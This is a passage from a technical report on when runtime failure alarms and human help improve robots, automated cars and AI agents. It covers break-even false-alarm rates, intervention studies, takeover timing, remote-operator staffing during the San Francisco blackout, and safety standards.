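Passing on probabilities is harder because components can fail at the same time, as Cao and colleagues found for camera and LiDAR detectors. Even if each detector has an accurate contract, an engineer cannot work out from the two contracts how often both detectors miss the same person. Measuring this in fog requires testing the detectors together, and CUBICS had fog results for only 22 people.

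## When is an alarm worth acting on?

To judge an alarm, engineers have to compare what is likely to happen if the system carries on with what is likely to happen if it responds. Even if a supervisor has an accurate estimate of how often a detector misses people in fog, that estimate is not enough to decide whether the car should stop, because the stop may come too late to prevent a collision or may cause one with the car behind.

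The basic rule is to intervene when the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost of intervening:

q × r × L > c

Acting on an alarm is worthwhile when qrL > c, where q is the probability of failure if the system carries on, r is the share of those failures that the response would prevent, L is the loss from a failure, and c is the loss from responding. Suppose a delivery robot needs one minute to stop and check its grip, and a dropped parcel delays it by 50 minutes. If the check prevents half of all drops, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a drop is above 4%. If it prevents only one drop in 50, it is never worthwhile, even when a drop is certain. A failure detector estimates only q, while the other three depend on the response and the job.

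### Failure detectors for robots

Recent research on robots has concentrated on q. The robots in these studies follow written instructions using vision-language-action models, the type that Zollo and Zemel tested. SAFE, a detector from 2025, uses a small network to estimate the risk of failure at every step from the model's internal activations. It learns from both successful and failed runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which needs no examples of failure. It raises an alarm when the robot's behaviour becomes inconsistent from one moment to the next or when the task stops progressing.

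*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a forecast. One network judges the current camera image, and another predicts the result of the robot's next few movements and rates the risk before the robot makes them. The paper compares ReAP with up to eight other detectors in four simulated settings. ReAP's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm, was 80%. On average, its alarms came 41% of the way through a failed run, counting a missed failure as 100%.

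Other detectors were faster or more accurate, but seldom both. In one setting, Diff-DAgger raised its alarms 16% of the way through, but its balanced accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance. In another, FIPER reached 81% balanced accuracy, but its alarms came, on average, 81% of the way through. Liu and colleagues then ran ReAP on a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. They recorded the alarms but let the robot carry on, so the results show how well ReAP predicted failures, not whether acting on its alarms would have prevented them.

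Developers set the threshold of a SAFE-style detector using successful runs, so that only a chosen share of them would trigger an alarm. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) explain in *SAFECAST* that this threshold becomes unreliable when the robot encounters clutter, new lighting or reworded instructions. They added runs with such changes to the training and calibration data. On a physical robot, this raised the detector's F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54 for one model. The F1 score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that flagged every run would have scored higher, at 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed.

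### Testing the alarm together with the response

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a robot acts on its alarms. They ran two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, through 1,562 simulated attempts at handling objects, of which 262 failed. They saved the complete state of the robot and its model every eight or ten steps so that they could return to any of these moments and try a different response from exactly the same situation. They did this 128,340 times.

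The study measures all penalties in resets, where a reset means abandoning the attempt and starting again. It sets the penalty for time so that a typical successful run totals 0.1. For OpenVLA-OFT, such a run takes 97 steps, so each step adds about 0.00103. The study compares acting on alarms with never intervening, in which case the robot continues until it succeeds or reaches the limit of 220 steps, and resets only after a failure.

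Under these assumptions, a correct alarm is worth little. A failed run ends in a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the remaining steps. A false alarm forces a full reset and another attempt, which may fail.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

Let p be the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures that the detector catches, t the average step at which it catches them, T the length of a failed run and k the cost of a step. The average saving per attempt is

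p × d × k (T − t)

If f is the false-alarm rate, the average cost of false alarms per attempt is

(1 − p) × f × (Δ + C)

Here Δ is the cost of a reset minus the steps that the robot did not take because the alarm interrupted it. C is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start without intervening. Setting the saving equal to the cost gives the break-even rate:

f* = p / (1 − p) × d k (T − t) / (Δ + C)

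Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied this to a simple detector that raises an alarm when the robot's hand has hardly moved for some time. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7% of attempts. The detector caught 87.9% of these failures, at step 133 of 220 on average, so each correct alarm saved 87 steps, or 0.090 resets. False alarms came at step 62 on average, in runs that would have succeeded at step 116, so Δ is 0.944. C is 0.297, which brings the cost of a false alarm to 1.241 resets. The break-even rate is therefore

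f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090 / 1.241 ≈ 1.01%

The detector's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%. In 1,000 attempts, it would catch about 121 of 137 failures, saving 10.8 resets. It would also interrupt about 63 of the 863 runs that were going to succeed, losing 77.7 resets, so one false alarm cancels out the savings from about 14 correct ones. Spread over the 800 tasks completed, the net loss is 0.0835 resets per task, which raises the total per task by 28% compared with never intervening.

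Even if a detector recognised every failure at the first step, acting on its alarms would be worthwhile only if its false-alarm rate stayed below 2.8–3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0–2.4% for π0.5, depending on when the false alarms occur. Real detectors often far exceed such limits. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set a SAFE-style detector to give 5% false alarms, and it gave 26.5% on new data. Acting on its alarms added about 0.50 resets per task. Stopping every unfinished run at step 168, without any detector, would have added only 0.004.

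The limit on false alarms rises when failures are more common. If half of all attempts failed and the other inputs stayed the same, the limit would be about 10% for a detector that caught every failure. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tested deliberately weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT. In three of six evaluations of these versions, the SAFE-style detector did better than never intervening. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per task, in a setting where 34% of attempts failed.

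The usual measures of prediction did little to reveal these losses. Across 15 combinations of detector and test set, 61 of 75 results on five measures of accuracy and timing favoured the detector. Yet there was no combination in which acting on the alarms led to demonstrably smaller losses than never intervening. One reason is that every failure in the study lasted the full 220 steps, so run length alone was enough to identify a failure. Over complete runs, the hand-movement detector gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 98% of the time. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used only the early part of each run, the figure fell to 64%.

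### Can the robot still recover?

An alarm is worth more if the response can rescue the attempt. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues call a moment recoverable if the robot would succeed from there at least half the time within the remaining steps. They estimated this cautiously by running the robot repeatedly from saved states. Of 66 failed OpenVLA-OFT runs, only 14 contained a moment that was recoverable if the robot carried on. The other 52 did not meet the threshold even at the first saved state.

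They also tried a scripted recovery, in which the robot freezes, puts down anything it is holding, pulls back its arm and then resumes the task. When the robot could either do this or carry on, 34 of the 66 runs had a moment from which they could be recovered. The last such moment typically came at step 64, long before the hand-movement detector's average alarm at step 133. The detector is only part of the problem, because the chance to recover often disappears so early that even alarms at random times would miss it in about 73% of recoverable runs.

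The script can also make things worse. In one test with a weakened model, 50 of 51 failed runs had a moment from which the robot could recover by carrying on, but only 43 had one from which it could recover by using the script. On the two main test sets, the losses from acting on alarms were much smaller with the script than with a reset, but no detector was demonstrably better than never intervening.

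### When a failure does harm

RESCUE's conclusion depends on the penalty assigned to a failure. All the tests took place in simulation, every failure was a timeout, and the penalties were assumptions. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues varied the penalty for time tenfold and the hand-movement detector still came out worse, but they did not include a penalty for physical harm. Crushing a hand would be far worse than a timeout that wastes a few seconds and requires a reset.

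The formula can include harm. Suppose every failure causes damage worth H resets unless an alarm prevents it, and a stop comes in time for a share r of the failures caught. The break-even rate becomes

f* = p / (1 − p) × d [k (T − t) + rH] / [Δ + C + H p / (1 − p)]

The last term is there because the new attempt after a false alarm can also do damage. The damage figures below are purely illustrative, and the other inputs come from the OpenVLA-OFT case:

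| Damage per failure | Break-even rate if stopping prevents half of it | Break-even rate if stopping prevents 5% of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 reset | 5.9% | 1.4% |
| 10 resets | 25% | 2.9% |
| 100 resets | 41% | 4.1% |

If stopping prevents half of the damage, acting on alarms becomes worthwhile once a failure costs about 1.3 resets more than in RESCUE. At a failure cost of 100 resets, the same detector, with its 7.25% false-alarm rate, would reduce the total cost per completed task from 16.2 resets to 10.0.

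If stopping prevents only 5% of the damage, acting on the alarms is still not worthwhile, however severe the harm. The break-even rate cannot exceed d × r, which is 4.4% here. The robot has to repeat a dangerous task after every false alarm, and the extra attempts do more damage than the few timely stops prevent. An engineer who justifies a supervisor by the severity of an accident therefore also needs evidence that its alarms come early enough.

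This calculation assumes that stopping is harmless. For a car, a false alarm also creates the risk of a rear-end collision, as in Khastgir and colleagues' water-spray example.

### Safety gained and availability lost

Many engineers would rather not put a price on an injury. They can instead report safety and availability separately, using three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). Safety gain is the hazard the supervisor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes how engineers can make such comparisons in a simulator by running the same scenarios with and without the supervisor.

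The result depends heavily on what counts as a hazard. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose brakes relied on a pedestrian detector. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and in most runs they disturbed the camera image with smoke, glare, noise or a similar fault. The supervisor stopped the car when the image lost contrast or a detection appeared implausibly. They scored it in two ways:

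| What counts as a hazard | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detection error in an image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision with the pedestrian | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The supervisor caught three-quarters of the errors with little downside when judged by the first method. It prevented about four of eight collisions but eliminated 80% of the driving when judged by the second. The simulation exaggerates both the collisions prevented and the driving lost, because the car could stop instantly and did not set off again after an alarm. The contrast between the methods is still real, because a false alarm on one image barely affects the first score but can end the whole journey in the second.

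A false alarm can also reduce safety directly. In another test, Guerin and colleagues studied a drone that must find an emergency landing site in a city. If the supervisor rejects every site, the drone stops its motors and parachutes down wherever it is. The supervisor's safety gain was 0.805 when measured by the unsafe sites it rejected, but 0.108 when measured by where the drone finally landed, because a rejected site was sometimes the best one available.

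Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used the same measures to test their fuzzy-rule monitor on images from real roads. They counted a missed car as hazardous only if it was directly ahead. A supervisor based on a neural network removed most of these hazards but rejected usable outputs so often that its availability cost was 0.77. The fuzzy-rule monitor had an availability cost of only 0.03 but a safety gain of zero, although Salvi and colleagues conclude that it can improve safety without sacrificing availability. Only about a dozen of the roughly 2,300 test images contained a hazardous error, too few to rank the supervisors reliably.

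The trade-off remains when a system uses more checks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes three checks applied in sequence to a camera system that finds the runway during landing. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the operational design domain, the second looks for unusual brightness, colour or detail, and the third examines the network's internal values. An image must pass all three, so each extra check can catch more errors but can also reject more good images.

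### The same problem in AI agents

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions in *The Intervention Paradox*, which studied AI agents on tasks that are easier to repeat than driving. They trained a critic, a small language model that predicts whether an agent will fail. The critic gave a failing run a higher risk than a successful one 94% of the time. When the predicted risk exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, undoing actions reduced one agent's success rate from 64% to 38%.

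The interventions rescued some runs that would have failed and disrupted others that would have succeeded. The overall change in the success rate is

failure rate × recovery rate − success rate × disruption rate

Intervening therefore helps only if the failure rate is higher than

disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate)

In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, the recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate was 56%, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of the time for intervention to help. It failed 89% of the time, and in the full test of 202 tasks the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before any deployment. But an agent that succeeds in 11% of 50 tasks has only five or six successes to disrupt, so a single pilot gives only a very rough estimate of the disruption rate.

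Vasudev and colleagues estimated that even if the critic had triggered interventions only in runs that were certain to fail, success on the research questions would have risen by just 4 to 8 points. Letting the agent attempt each question twice and always picking the better answer would have added 7 to 11 points, because a second attempt never interrupts a good run.

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows why better calibration may not help a supervisor choose how to respond to an alarm. Two agents can have the same 80% risk of failure even if a stronger model could rescue only one of them. The right response is to hand that agent's task to the stronger model and abandon the other task, but no risk threshold can distinguish the two cases. Among household tasks with a predicted risk above 70%, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and abandoning the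 task in 48%.

Zhang and colleagues recalibrated a confidence score and reduced its calibration error from 46 percentage points to less than one. The quality of the decisions did not change, because recalibration left the cases in the same order. They then used the same inputs to train a model to predict the benefit of handing over instead of the risk of failure. This reduced the average gap between the decisions made and the best possible ones from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where success scores 1 and failure scores −1.

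A controller trained on the results of intervening still did better than one that reacted to the risk of failure when the intervention was a real handover to a stronger model. On 300 new tasks, the first handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded in 45%, while the second handed over 48% and succeeded in 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems, where intervening only meant having the same model check its own answer.

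False alarms matter less when the response to them uses few resources. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a method that restarts unpromising runs and uses 15–20% fewer tokens at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Because a second attempt may succeed by luck, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions over equal numbers of attempts.

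To learn how much each response helped, Zhang and colleagues had to try the alternatives from the same starting point, as in RESCUE. This roughly doubled the work of collecting data, though in one set of tests a quarter of the extra trials gave 92% of the improvement. Carmakers can do the same in a simulator but not on a public road, where nobody can replay the moment before a collision to see whether braking would have prevented it.

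## When does it help to call in a person?

Calling in a person helps when they have information that the machine lacks and the machine can stay safe until they respond. A delivery robot that cannot tell which of two doors is correct can wait on the pavement for an answer. But a car that loses track of its lane at 100 km/h travels 28 metres each second while its driver works out what is wrong.

People oversee autonomous vehicles and robots in three main roles, and each role needs something different from an uncertainty estimate:

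| Role | What the estimate has to convey | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Driver who watches the road continuously | Where the automation is struggling, at a glance | Often a second or two |
| Driver who may do other things until the car requests a takeover | One clear alarm, early enough to act on | Several seconds |
| Remote operator who answers a vehicle's questions | The specific question and the possible answers | Seconds to minutes, if the vehicle can wait safely |

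### Showing uncertainty to a driver who is watching

With partial automation, software steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road at all times. A display of the car's uncertainty could show the driver when to watch more closely. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes two simulator experiments from 2013 that found benefits but opposite effects on trust. Helldin and colleagues used abstract bars, and drivers who saw them took control sooner but trusted the automation less. Beller and colleagues used a simple human-like symbol, which made drivers more aware of the situation and raised their trust.

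Lower trust can be appropriate, since a driver should distrust a car that handles snow badly. A change in trust therefore means little unless the experimenters also consider how reliable the automation was. How soon and how safely drivers take control is better evidence.

Abstract displays can also hide the source of the uncertainty. A bar at 60% does not show whether the car has lost the lane markings or cannot identify a cyclist, and the driver would have to look in a different place for each. Kunze and colleagues warned in 2019 that drivers who are busy with something else may not notice that the display has changed. Adding detail does not always help. In one comparison of displays, showing the car's own planned path increased trust, but showing the predicted paths of other road users added to the drivers' mental load.

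Some newer experiments test displays that show what the car is doing rather than how uncertain it is. *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* (2025) compared three types of display in scenes of varying complexity. Mean reaction times ranged from 0.44 to 2.07 seconds, but each group had only six participants, too few to show which display is best.

### Why attention fades

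A display helps only drivers who look at it, and a reliable car gives drivers little reason to look. In experiments the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps and missed more of them after the first half-hour. If a car's automation needs help once in 1,000 hours, someone who drives 300 hours a year will have to watch for more than three years between emergencies.

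Drivers respond to danger, but even a failure of the automation may not keep them watchful for long. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), participants completed three drives in a simulated car that let them do other things until they were needed. They watched the road more and took control more often when the risk was high. During the third drive, the automation failed. Participants' trust fell at once but later recovered fully, and their monitoring rose when the failure began, then quickly dropped.

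An uncertainty display might direct a driver's limited attention to the few minutes that need it, but only if the estimate rises before the automation fails. In tests by Lehmann and colleagues, satellite-image models stayed confident in heavy cloud. A driving network that stayed confident with similarly obscured images would encourage the driver to look away when they most needed to watch the road.

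### Asking a driver to take over

With conditional automation, drivers may read or watch a film, but they must take over when the car signals them to. The car must therefore predict how long this will take. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. A 2025 version of the review reports mean takeover times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72. At 100 km/h, a car travels 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and 550 metres in 19.79.

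A warning time based on the average driver would leave many drivers too little time to take over. Older drivers typically need longer than younger ones, and the time needed also depends on what the driver was doing and how urgent the situation is. After regaining control, the driver still needs time to brake or change lane. However, Liang and colleagues point out that a very long warning time can make drivers less alert.

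A fixed warning time may therefore suit few situations well. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology in which the car requested a takeover seven seconds before it would reach a collision ahead. Each participant experienced nine takeovers, with three levels of traffic and three versions of a distracting task. They then said how much more or less time they would have liked, up to ten seconds either way. A car could use such answers to adapt the timing of its warnings to the traffic and what the driver is doing.

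The uncertainty estimate has to predict trouble at least as far ahead as the time a person needs to take over. If a car alerts the driver only once it can no longer detect the lane, the alert comes too late. Records of human interventions are not ideal for training such an alarm, because people often judge a situation to be dangerous some time before they act. Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, addressed this with a wheeled off-road robot. Three people watched recordings of each approach to a hazard and marked the first moment at which carrying on would lead into it. Kang and Seo trained an alarm to predict that moment up to four seconds ahead. They chose four seconds because road designers commonly allow drivers 2.5 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard.

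At five new sites, this alarm caught 85 of 142 hazards, while the best of nine other methods caught 26. Kang and Seo had set every method to give about ten false alarms per hour. That rate may be tolerable at sites like these, where the ground is rough and there are dozens of hazards an hour. If a car had the same alarm and met one hazard in ten hours, its driver would get about 170 false alarms for each hazard caught, and would probably soon ignore the alarm.

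### Warnings in the operating theatre

The same difficulty affects surgical robots, whose operators are already paying attention. Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, tested a robot that steers a guidewire and catheter through the brain's veins towards places where doctors could implant electrodes. A second network estimates the chance that the robot will fail within the next 20 control steps and displays a warning when this chance reaches 50%.

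In simulation, the warnings preceded at least 99.3% of failures, and at most 6.7% of successful runs triggered one. They typically came 2.9 to 3.6 seconds before the failure. A doctor who took as long to respond as the average driver in the takeover studies would have less than a second left to prevent it.

Robertshaw and colleagues then ran the physical robot 20 times through 3D-printed models of the veins, and it reached its target 14 times. The predicted risk rose before failures, but it also rose during successful runs. It averaged more than 50% through much of the later part of those runs on the longer of the two routes, and rose to about 40–60% on the shorter one. A doctor who relied on the warnings would have had to check many runs that were going well.

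The likely cause is distribution shift, since the catheter's movements and position tracking differed from those in the simulation. Robertshaw and colleagues want to recalibrate the network with data from the physical robot. They also let the robot pull back the guidewire automatically when the predicted risk stayed above 80%, but they did no matching runs without this response, so nobody knows whether it helped. Pulling back could prolong a procedure or cause more contact with the wall of the vein, so they want a human operator to decide when the automatic response is active.

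### Robots that ask before they act

A robot that has not yet started to move can give a person much more time. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, a method a robot uses to decide when to ask. Suppose somebody tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A large language model proposes four possible next steps, adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and then scores all five.

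KnowNo uses conformal prediction to decide which options remain plausible. If the cut-off is 0.20 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35 and the other options 0.10 in total, both bowls remain, so the robot asks which one to use. If only one option remains, it acts without asking. Ren and colleagues calibrated the cut-off with 400 labelled examples. Labelling took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. KnowNo's guarantee holds on average over situations like those used for calibration.

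A task with several steps needs a stricter cut-off, because one wrong step can spoil the whole task. Ren and colleagues therefore rate each calibration task by the lowest score the model gave the correct option at any step, so that the guarantee applies to the whole sequence.

They tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen:

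| | Sorting food, several steps | Kitchen tasks, one step |
|---|---|---|
| Target for correct plans | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans with KnowNo | 76% | 87% |
| Tasks completed with KnowNo | 74% | 76% |
| Tasks completed without help | 38% | 51% |
| How often the robot asked | 58% of steps, 92% of runs | 67% of tasks |

The robot completed many more tasks with help, but it needed help most of the time. KnowNo met both targets for correct plans, but the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because it can drop a bowl even after choosing the right one. A simpler rule, which adds options until their scores reach a fixed total, produced equally good plans but made the robot ask for help in 72% of sorting steps and 81% of kitchen tasks.

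The guarantee still holds with a weaker language model, but the robot asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which tended to favour certain answer letters, the planner still met the 85% target for kitchen tasks but needed help in 86% of them.

The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly. If people answered 5% of the kitchen robot's questions wrongly, the share of correct plans could fall by about three percentage points, from 87% to just below the 85% target. Someone who has to help with two tasks out of three may well become careless.

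### How much does each question help?

The most valuable questions concern the decisions about which the robot is least certain. *ENCP* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated agent that follows written directions through buildings. The agent asks for help when the number of plausible actions exceeds a limit, and the simulator then supplies the correct action:

| When the agent asks | Help rate | Success rate |
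|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 plausible actions | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 plausible actions | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 plausible action | 68.7% | 98.8% |

Each percentage point of help initially adds about 0.9 points of success, but only 0.2 between the last two rows. An engineer with few operators would set a high limit and accept more failures. These figures are the best case, because the simulator has complete information about the building and never makes a mistake.

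Other successors to KnowNo change who helps the robot or how it decides to ask. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), an uncertain robot can ask a person or other robots on its team for help. *VLAConf* (2026) briefly hands control to an expert program. It selected which runs to help from complete recordings, so its results do not show whether a live request would have come in time.

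Conformal prediction works better for choosing between a few written plans than for controlling continuous movement. For robots that turn images directly into movements, *INSIGHT* (2025) found it useful mainly as a baseline, and had more success with a network that learned from changes in the model's uncertainty over time when to ask for help. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps a threshold for asking but sets it by running whole tasks. This accounts for uncertain movements that may be harmless and small early mistakes that can ruin the rest of the task.

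### Questions from driverless cars

Driverless taxis also request human help, but they do so in moving traffic. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, had about 70 remote operators on duty worldwide for about 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). When a car sends a question, such as how to get past an obstacle, an operator gives advice that the car can accept or reject. The operators do not drive the cars or watch them continuously.

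This arrangement avoids the long, uneventful monitoring that wears down a driver's attention, and lets each operator serve about 43 cars. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo wrote that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that the cars resolve the vast majority of questions themselves before an operator answers. In the same inquiry, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, said that if nobody answers, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

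An operator who gets several requests at once becomes less dependable. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested people who helped automated vehicles past road works while handling one to four simultaneous requests. They were less able to respond promptly as the number of vehicles increased. With four requests, vehicles waited longest on average, and some operators coped much better than others. The study suggests automating more of the manual work so that each request takes less effort.

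Operators can also be wrong, and the car may not detect the error. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says every company claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. A car can check whether a suggested path is clear, but when it requests help because it can't reliably interpret something, such as the bus's stop sign, it is poorly equipped to judge the answer.

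All seven companies in the inquiry refused to disclose how often their vehicles signal for help. Without that figure, outsiders cannot judge whether the companies have enough operators, and Waymo had too few in December 2025.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They sometimes send an operator a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, a precaution that dates from the company's early operations. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

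The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that confirmation requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. Operators took longer to answer, and some cars waited for them at junctions where the signals were out. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The count includes cars held up by congestion and other drivers, so not every stop involved a dark signal.

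Even a small share of long stops can do harm in an emergency. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The agency warns that its records probably miss many incidents and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

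Waymo attributed the delays on the hotline and in answering the cars to the same surge in requests, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a county transport authority's summary of a later hearing. The back-up channel therefore failed at the same time as the main one.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that some experts first suspected the cars had lost their mobile phone connection. Waymo points to the backlog of requests instead, but the number of requests may not be the whole explanation. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, 70 operators could have handled them in about 50 minutes. Either the answers took much longer, or far fewer operators were available, or many requests had other causes.

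In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law scholar, speculates that companies may lack good methods for sorting and assigning requests for help when there are too many. A poorly managed queue can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Some of the stopped Waymo cars in San Francisco were blocking others, so operators might have had to free them in a particular order. If blocked cars also send requests, every delay creates more of them.

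### Why staffing for the average fails

A fleet's need for operators depends on how often each car asks and how long an answer takes. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 cars each ask one question every five hours and that an answer takes 30 seconds. The fleet then sends 200 requests an hour, and the work amounts to

200 × 30 / 3,600 ≈ 1.7 operators

Two operators can just keep up with the requests. But requests arrive at irregular times, so a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of more than a minute, assuming answer times also vary. A third operator would cut the average wait to about seven seconds, and a fourth to just over one second.

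Four operators are enough as long as the cars' requests for help are independent. A typical ten minutes brings 33 requests, and four operators can answer 80. Random variation alone would almost never push the number that high. But a blackout causes the same problem for all the cars. If each car then requests help every ten minutes, the fleet sends 6,000 requests an hour, which is enough work for 50 operators.

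With only four people on duty, most of the fleet would soon stop. If no car could resolve its question without help, about 580 of the 1,000 would be waiting after ten minutes. The queue would stop growing only when few cars were left to send new questions. By then, about 920 cars would be stationary, and each would wait almost two hours for an answer.

A ten-hour blackout once a year raises the yearly average from 200 requests an hour to about 207, so a manager who looked only at that average would miss this danger and see no reason to hire anyone. The danger can exist even if the uncertainty estimates are perfectly calibrated. A car's high uncertainty at a dark junction is justified, but its estimate contains no information about how many other cars are requesting help at the same moment.

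Keeping 50 operators ready for one day a year would be expensive, so it makes more sense to reduce the number of requests. Waymo now marks the region of a blackout for its cars and has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026 that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out" to an operator at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the example, if this information removed 95% of the fleet's 6,000 requests an hour, the remaining 300 would need 2.5 operators.

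In effect, Waymo has raised the acceptable uncertainty for one situation. The cars can proceed more decisively because a dark signal is much easier to interpret when the whole district has lost power. But the change also removes a human check, and an error in the marked region would affect every car there. For example, a signal at the edge of the region may have failed in only one direction, while cross traffic still has a green light.

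The remedy covers only the shared cause that Waymo now knows about. In November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo paused its service again after some of its cars blocked junctions, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Information about a flood can help a car choose another route, but the car still can't drive safely through deep water. A fleet therefore needs a fallback that works for hundreds of cars at once without a response from a person. Pulling over may be enough for one truck on a freeway, but a fleet in a crowded city may not find enough places to stop.

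## Do safety standards and laws allow requirements that change at run time?

Safety standards generally allow a system to switch between requirements that people approved before release. They offer much less support for a system that works out a looser requirement for itself. Most standards are voluntary, but manufacturers use them to show authorities and courts that a product is acceptably safe. The main ones compare as follows:

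| Standard or guidance | Requirements fixed before release? | Run-time monitoring or uncertainty estimates? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, safety electronics in general | Yes | Fault detection | Records of each development step, independent assessment |
| ISO 26262, car electronics | Yes, as safety goals with integrity levels | Fault detection and a switch to a safe state | Analyses, tests, safety case |
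| ISO 21448, driving functions | Yes, as acceptance criteria | Monitoring, on the road and across the fleet | Tests against numerical targets |
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in cars | Yes, with revisions as evidence arrives | Both, as possible measures | Assurance argument |
| UL 4600, autonomous products | The developer decides and must justify it | Monitoring through performance indicators | Safety case, independent assessment |
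| ASTM F3269, aircraft | Yes, as limits on behaviour | Monitoring is the core of the method | Assurance of the monitor and fallback |
| EASA guidance on AI in aviation | Yes, for a model that no longer learns | Both | Assurance of data, training and operation |

### Integrity levels come first

Under IEC 61508, engineers analyse the hazards, give each safety function an integrity level from 1 to 4, and specify its requirements before they design the software. The published edition dates from 2010. Voting on its successor, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

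The 2010 edition rates software techniques for each integrity level. It recommends against dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges its functions on the remaining hardware after a fault, at levels 2 to 4. It highly recommends graceful degradation, which means dropping less important functions to preserve the critical ones, at levels 3 and 4. Neither technique involves changing a limit on uncertainty, but under these ratings, a reduced mode that engineers have prepared is preferable to an arrangement the system works out for itself. Conditional safety certificates fit these ratings well.

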